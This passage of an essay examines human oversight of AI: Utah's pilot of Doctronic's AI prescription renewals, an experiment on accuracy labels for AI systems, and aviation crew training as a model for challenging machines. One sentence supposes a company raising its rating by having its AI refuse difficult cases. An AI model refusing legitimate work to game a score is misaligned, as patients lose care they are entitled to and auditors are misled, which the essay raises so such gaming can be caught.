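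This might mislead a patient into thinking the AI is as answerable as a doctor. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy pointed out in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that Doctronic's terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals.

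A $200 cap would remove most of the company's financial reason to be careful. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 causes $50,000 of harm. The expected harm is $5 per renewal, which is more than the fee, but the company would expect to pay only 2 cents. Insurance helps patients only if they can first hold the company liable.

It is still unclear whether they can. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) preserves the legal remedies of anyone the AI harms and spares doctors from discipline if their only role is to be the named prescriber. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't settled whether the company takes on the responsibility a doctor would normally have, mostly because no one has asked them to decide it.

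Other insurers are wary of covering AI. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An insurer that covers an AI has a reason to demand evidence that the AI is safe and to charge more if it makes mistakes. But the insurer needs a record of claims to set a sensible price, and a new service doesn't have one.

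The first nine months don't show whether insurance makes patients more willing to use the service. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Some patients probably came for the price or because they couldn't see a doctor soon, and many may not have known about the insurance. Doctronic could test this by telling a random half of visitors about the policy, then comparing how many in each group request a renewal and how carefully they answer the health questions.

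Evidence on safety is also thin. Fortune reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time. The company's proposal to the state, attached to the agreement, traces that figure to a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, where it measured how often treatment plans matched. The AI's main diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81% of cases, and the study wasn't about renewing prescriptions. Nonalgorithmic reports a later company figure of 97% agreement, but also 13 renewals that were flagged for safety concerns and where both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI. Calculating an error rate from those 13 would require knowing how many renewals the doctors reviewed.

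Utah's other safeguards don't depend on what patients feel. The AI can't prescribe new medicines or renew controlled drugs, and doctors must review the first renewals before they reach a pharmacy. In July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

Some of the safeguards are weaker than they sound. The state's memorandum says the list of medicines excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine that, according to Nonalgorithmic, requires blood tests to use safely. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter asking for a halt (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026).

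According to the memorandum, ordinary renewals aren't very thorough either. Doctors often approve them from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills based only on dispensing records. Patients who run out of medicine may also come to harm. These are fair points, but by the memorandum's own account, missing records matter most for long-term illnesses, which are what Doctronic's renewals are for. A useful study would follow similar patients who renew through either the AI or a busy clinic, and compare how many in each group end up in hospital.

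### Labels that improve choices without increasing use

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about a label for AI systems that had passed an audit. The label increased people's trust and their willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. But participants were responding to hypothetical systems. A label would also do harm if it raised trust in bad systems just as much.

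Regulation can have a similar effect. Irlenbusch describes a large field experiment by Godinho de Matos and Adjerid, in which consent forms that complied with European privacy law led customers to share more data. The customers may have better understood what they were agreeing to, or the forms may only have reassured them.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels on AI systems improve people's choices. The 330 participants judged whether skin marks were cancerous, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were fake, making ten decisions of each kind. They could decide alone or delegate to one of ten AI systems, and earned about 10 cents for each correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%.

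Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy score, but a third of the poor systems also had a high score, just as a real system may do well on a benchmark and badly in use. The researchers expected people to get about 55% right on their own. The table shows the expected accuracy of a randomly chosen system, calculated from the study's design, and how much seeing the scores improved people's results.

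| Poor systems out of ten | Accuracy of a random system | Accuracy of a random system with a high score | Extra correct answers per ten decisions when people saw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) |

The scores had no significant effect on how often people delegated. They helped because people who delegated chose better systems, as with the label in the diagnosis example.

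This result partly supports the sceptic. With six poor systems, the scores should have made delegating worthwhile, but people delegated no more than before. With nine poor systems, delegating wasn't worthwhile even with the scores, yet people still delegated about a third of their decisions. They learned little over 30 rounds, although they found out after each decision whether it was right.

Even complete information didn't fix this. Another 30 participants could see which one of ten systems was good. They almost never chose one of the nine poor systems, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to the good one, which was right 90% of the time. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the AI. The experiment didn't test these explanations, and only distrust resembles a social habit. With just 10 cents at stake,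 some participants may also have enjoyed guessing.

The poor systems were also unrealistically bad. A system that answers yes-or-no questions correctly only 15% of the time is much worse than a coin toss, and people would do better to take the opposite of its advice. Real systems differ less in accuracy, so a label is less valuable and bad systems are harder to spot from experience.

People also have to understand what a label means. In the aircraft identification experiment, saying that a system had been extensively tested affected West Point cadets but made little difference to the public. Ratings can also affect the people they rate. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which hygiene grades in restaurant windows improved kitchens and drew customers to the cleaner restaurants. Public ratings of doctors and hospitals influenced patients' choices too, but gave providers a reason to avoid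 the sickest patients. An AI company could improve its score by having its system refuse difficult cases, so auditors should check which cases it refuses.

### Teaching co-pilots to challenge captains

Crew resource management, a form of aviation training, is the best evidence that rules can change social habits. It teaches captains to listen and junior crew to speak up. Airlines developed it because deference in the cockpit had led to deaths.

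In 1977, a KLM captain in Tenerife began his take-off without clearance. His flight engineer asked whether another jumbo jet was still on the runway, but the captain carried on. The two aircraft collided, and 583 people died. The next year, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while dealing with a landing gear problem, until the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Crew members had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough to make the captain land.

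American investigators recommended assertiveness training for junior crew. NASA held a workshop on the problem in 1979, and United started a training programme in 1981. In *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (1999), Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm write that early courses relied on psychological tests and general advice, and that some pilots dismissed them as "charm school". Later courses taught specific behaviours and had crews practise them together on full simulated flights. Regulators eventually made the training compulsory for airline crews.

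Crew training does seem to change behaviour. *Team Training in the Skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published evaluations. Crews generally liked the training, learned from it and worked together better afterwards, at least in simulators or when observed. O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues (2008) pooled 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour, and a medium effect on knowledge.

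It is much harder to show that the training prevents crashes. Flying has become safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, warning systems and air traffic control have improved as well. Crashes are also too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison. Suppose airlines have ten crashes in 10 million flights before the training and five in 10 million after it. Even if the training did nothing, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 30% of the time.

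Crews may also behave better while an evaluator is watching than on an ordinary flight. Helmreich and colleagues report that support for the training's principles can fade over time, that a few pilots reject them altogether, and that courses designed in the United States worked less well in countries where juniors are more reluctant to question their superiors. So training can change a social habit, but it needs to be repeated and doesn't work for everyone.

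It is less clear that similar training would help people challenge machines. The flight engineer in Tenerife had already spotted the danger and needed the captain to take him seriously, but people who supervise machines often don't notice that anything is wrong. A supervisor stops an error only if all four steps of supervision succeed. Suppose that a junior pilot has an 80% chance each of noticing an error, judging it correctly and having enough time, but only a 50% chance of daring to object. The pilot stops 26% of errors. Training that raised the chance of objecting to 90% would increase this to 46%. Now suppose that a driver notices only 30% of a car's errors but has a 90% chance of daring to take over, with the other two steps still at 80%. The driver stops 17% of errors, and raising the chance of daring to take over to 100% would increase this only to 19%.

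Training in speaking up should therefore help most where someone suspects an error but hesitates to act, such as a radiologist who doubts an AI's finding but fears having to justify overruling it. The training could include practice cases where the machine is wrong but reports high confidence, with a senior colleague who supports people when they raise reasonable doubts. It should also include cases where the machine is right, so that people don't learn to reject everything.
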